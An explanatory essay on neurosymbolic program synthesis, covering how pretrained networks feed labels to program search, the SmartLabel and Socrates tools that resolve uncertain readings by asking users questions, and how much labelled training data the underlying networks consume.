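Many everyday tasks combine a rule with recognition. "Blur every face except Alice's" is a short rule, but carrying it out requires recognising faces. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys methods that learn programs made of symbolic operations, often with neural networks as components. In the simplest arrangement, pretrained networks turn the raw input into labels such as "face" or "smiling", and program search finds the rule that combines them.

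Mell and colleagues used this arrangement for another set of 17 tasks, which involved finding particular events in videos of mice and traffic. With 100 labelled examples per task and ten minutes of search, the best programs had F1 scores between 0.38 and 1.00. Three scored 1.00, and these were the only ones the method had proved to be the best possible.

An exact program search treats a neural network's predictions as facts, so a wrong prediction can make it reject the correct program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to count the entries above five dollars in a handwritten ledger. The entries are 3, 0, 6 and 7, but the 0 is badly written. The user says that the answer is 2. If the network reads the 0 as an 8, the correct program returns 3 and the search rejects it.

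Their tool, SmartLabel, keeps several readings of an uncertain digit. It uses conformal prediction, which takes a set of pictures with known labels and finds how generous the network has to be for its list of possible readings to include the right one nearly always. For the ledger, it might get these lists:

```
entry 1: 3      entry 2: 0 or 8      entry 3: 6 or 9      entry 4: 7
```

The correct program can now return 2 or 3, so the search keeps it, but it also keeps many wrong programs. For example, "count the entries below 4" can return 1 or 2, and "count the entries between 2 and 8" can return 2 or 3.

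SmartLabel narrows down the candidate programs by asking the user questions. It can ask for the correct output on a new input, or for the correct reading of a single picture. It picks the question that rules out the most programs in the worst case. In the ledger example, with four candidates left, asking about the second entry eliminates at least one whatever the user answers, while asking about the third might eliminate none.

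Barnaby and colleagues tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks in photo editing, image search and arithmetic with pictures of digits. Each task started with two examples, which left about 1,500 possible programs on average. SmartLabel found the right program in 98% of runs, after an average of 4.9 questions. Choosing questions at random would have taken an average of 94. Two earlier question-asking methods found the right program in 65% and 58% of runs. The networks that read the inputs made mistakes in 30% of them, and in more than half of the photographs.

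The answers came from stored correct labels, so the experiment doesn't include mistakes a person might make. SmartLabel also started from a complete list of programs up to a certain size, in languages that could express every task.

Marking every face to blur in a crowded photograph is tedious, and one mistake can make the search rule out the right program. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Socrates that asks multiple-choice questions instead. If Alice has blurred every face but her own in one photograph, she might have meant to blur everyone else, everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph in which these rules would give different results, and asks which faces should stay clear.

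Socrates found the right program for every task in four areas, including photo editing and image search, whereas earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the tasks. People answered its questions 38% more accurately than requests for labels. Socrates uses a language model to word its questions, which brings in more background data.

### Counting the networks' data

SmartLabel needed about seven pieces of information from the user for each task, two examples and five answers. This count excludes what its networks had learned beforehand. The digits came from a collection of house numbers in street photographs, whose standard training set has 73,257 labelled digits. A digit reader trained on that set would have had about 10,000 times as many labels as the user supplied for one task. The photo tasks need networks that recognise objects. COCO, a standard collection for training such networks, has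 about 118,000 training photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

These labels are needed only once, since all 50 arithmetic tasks use the same digit reader. Its training set comes to about 1,500 labels per task, and that number falls with every new task. Training a separate network for each task would need new examples every time, so program search saves data here.

The saving is much smaller when labelling is the difficult part of the task. If a user wants to find rude emails, the program might be "keep the message if the network labels it rude". The search then has almost nothing to find, and how well the program works depends on the network's training data.
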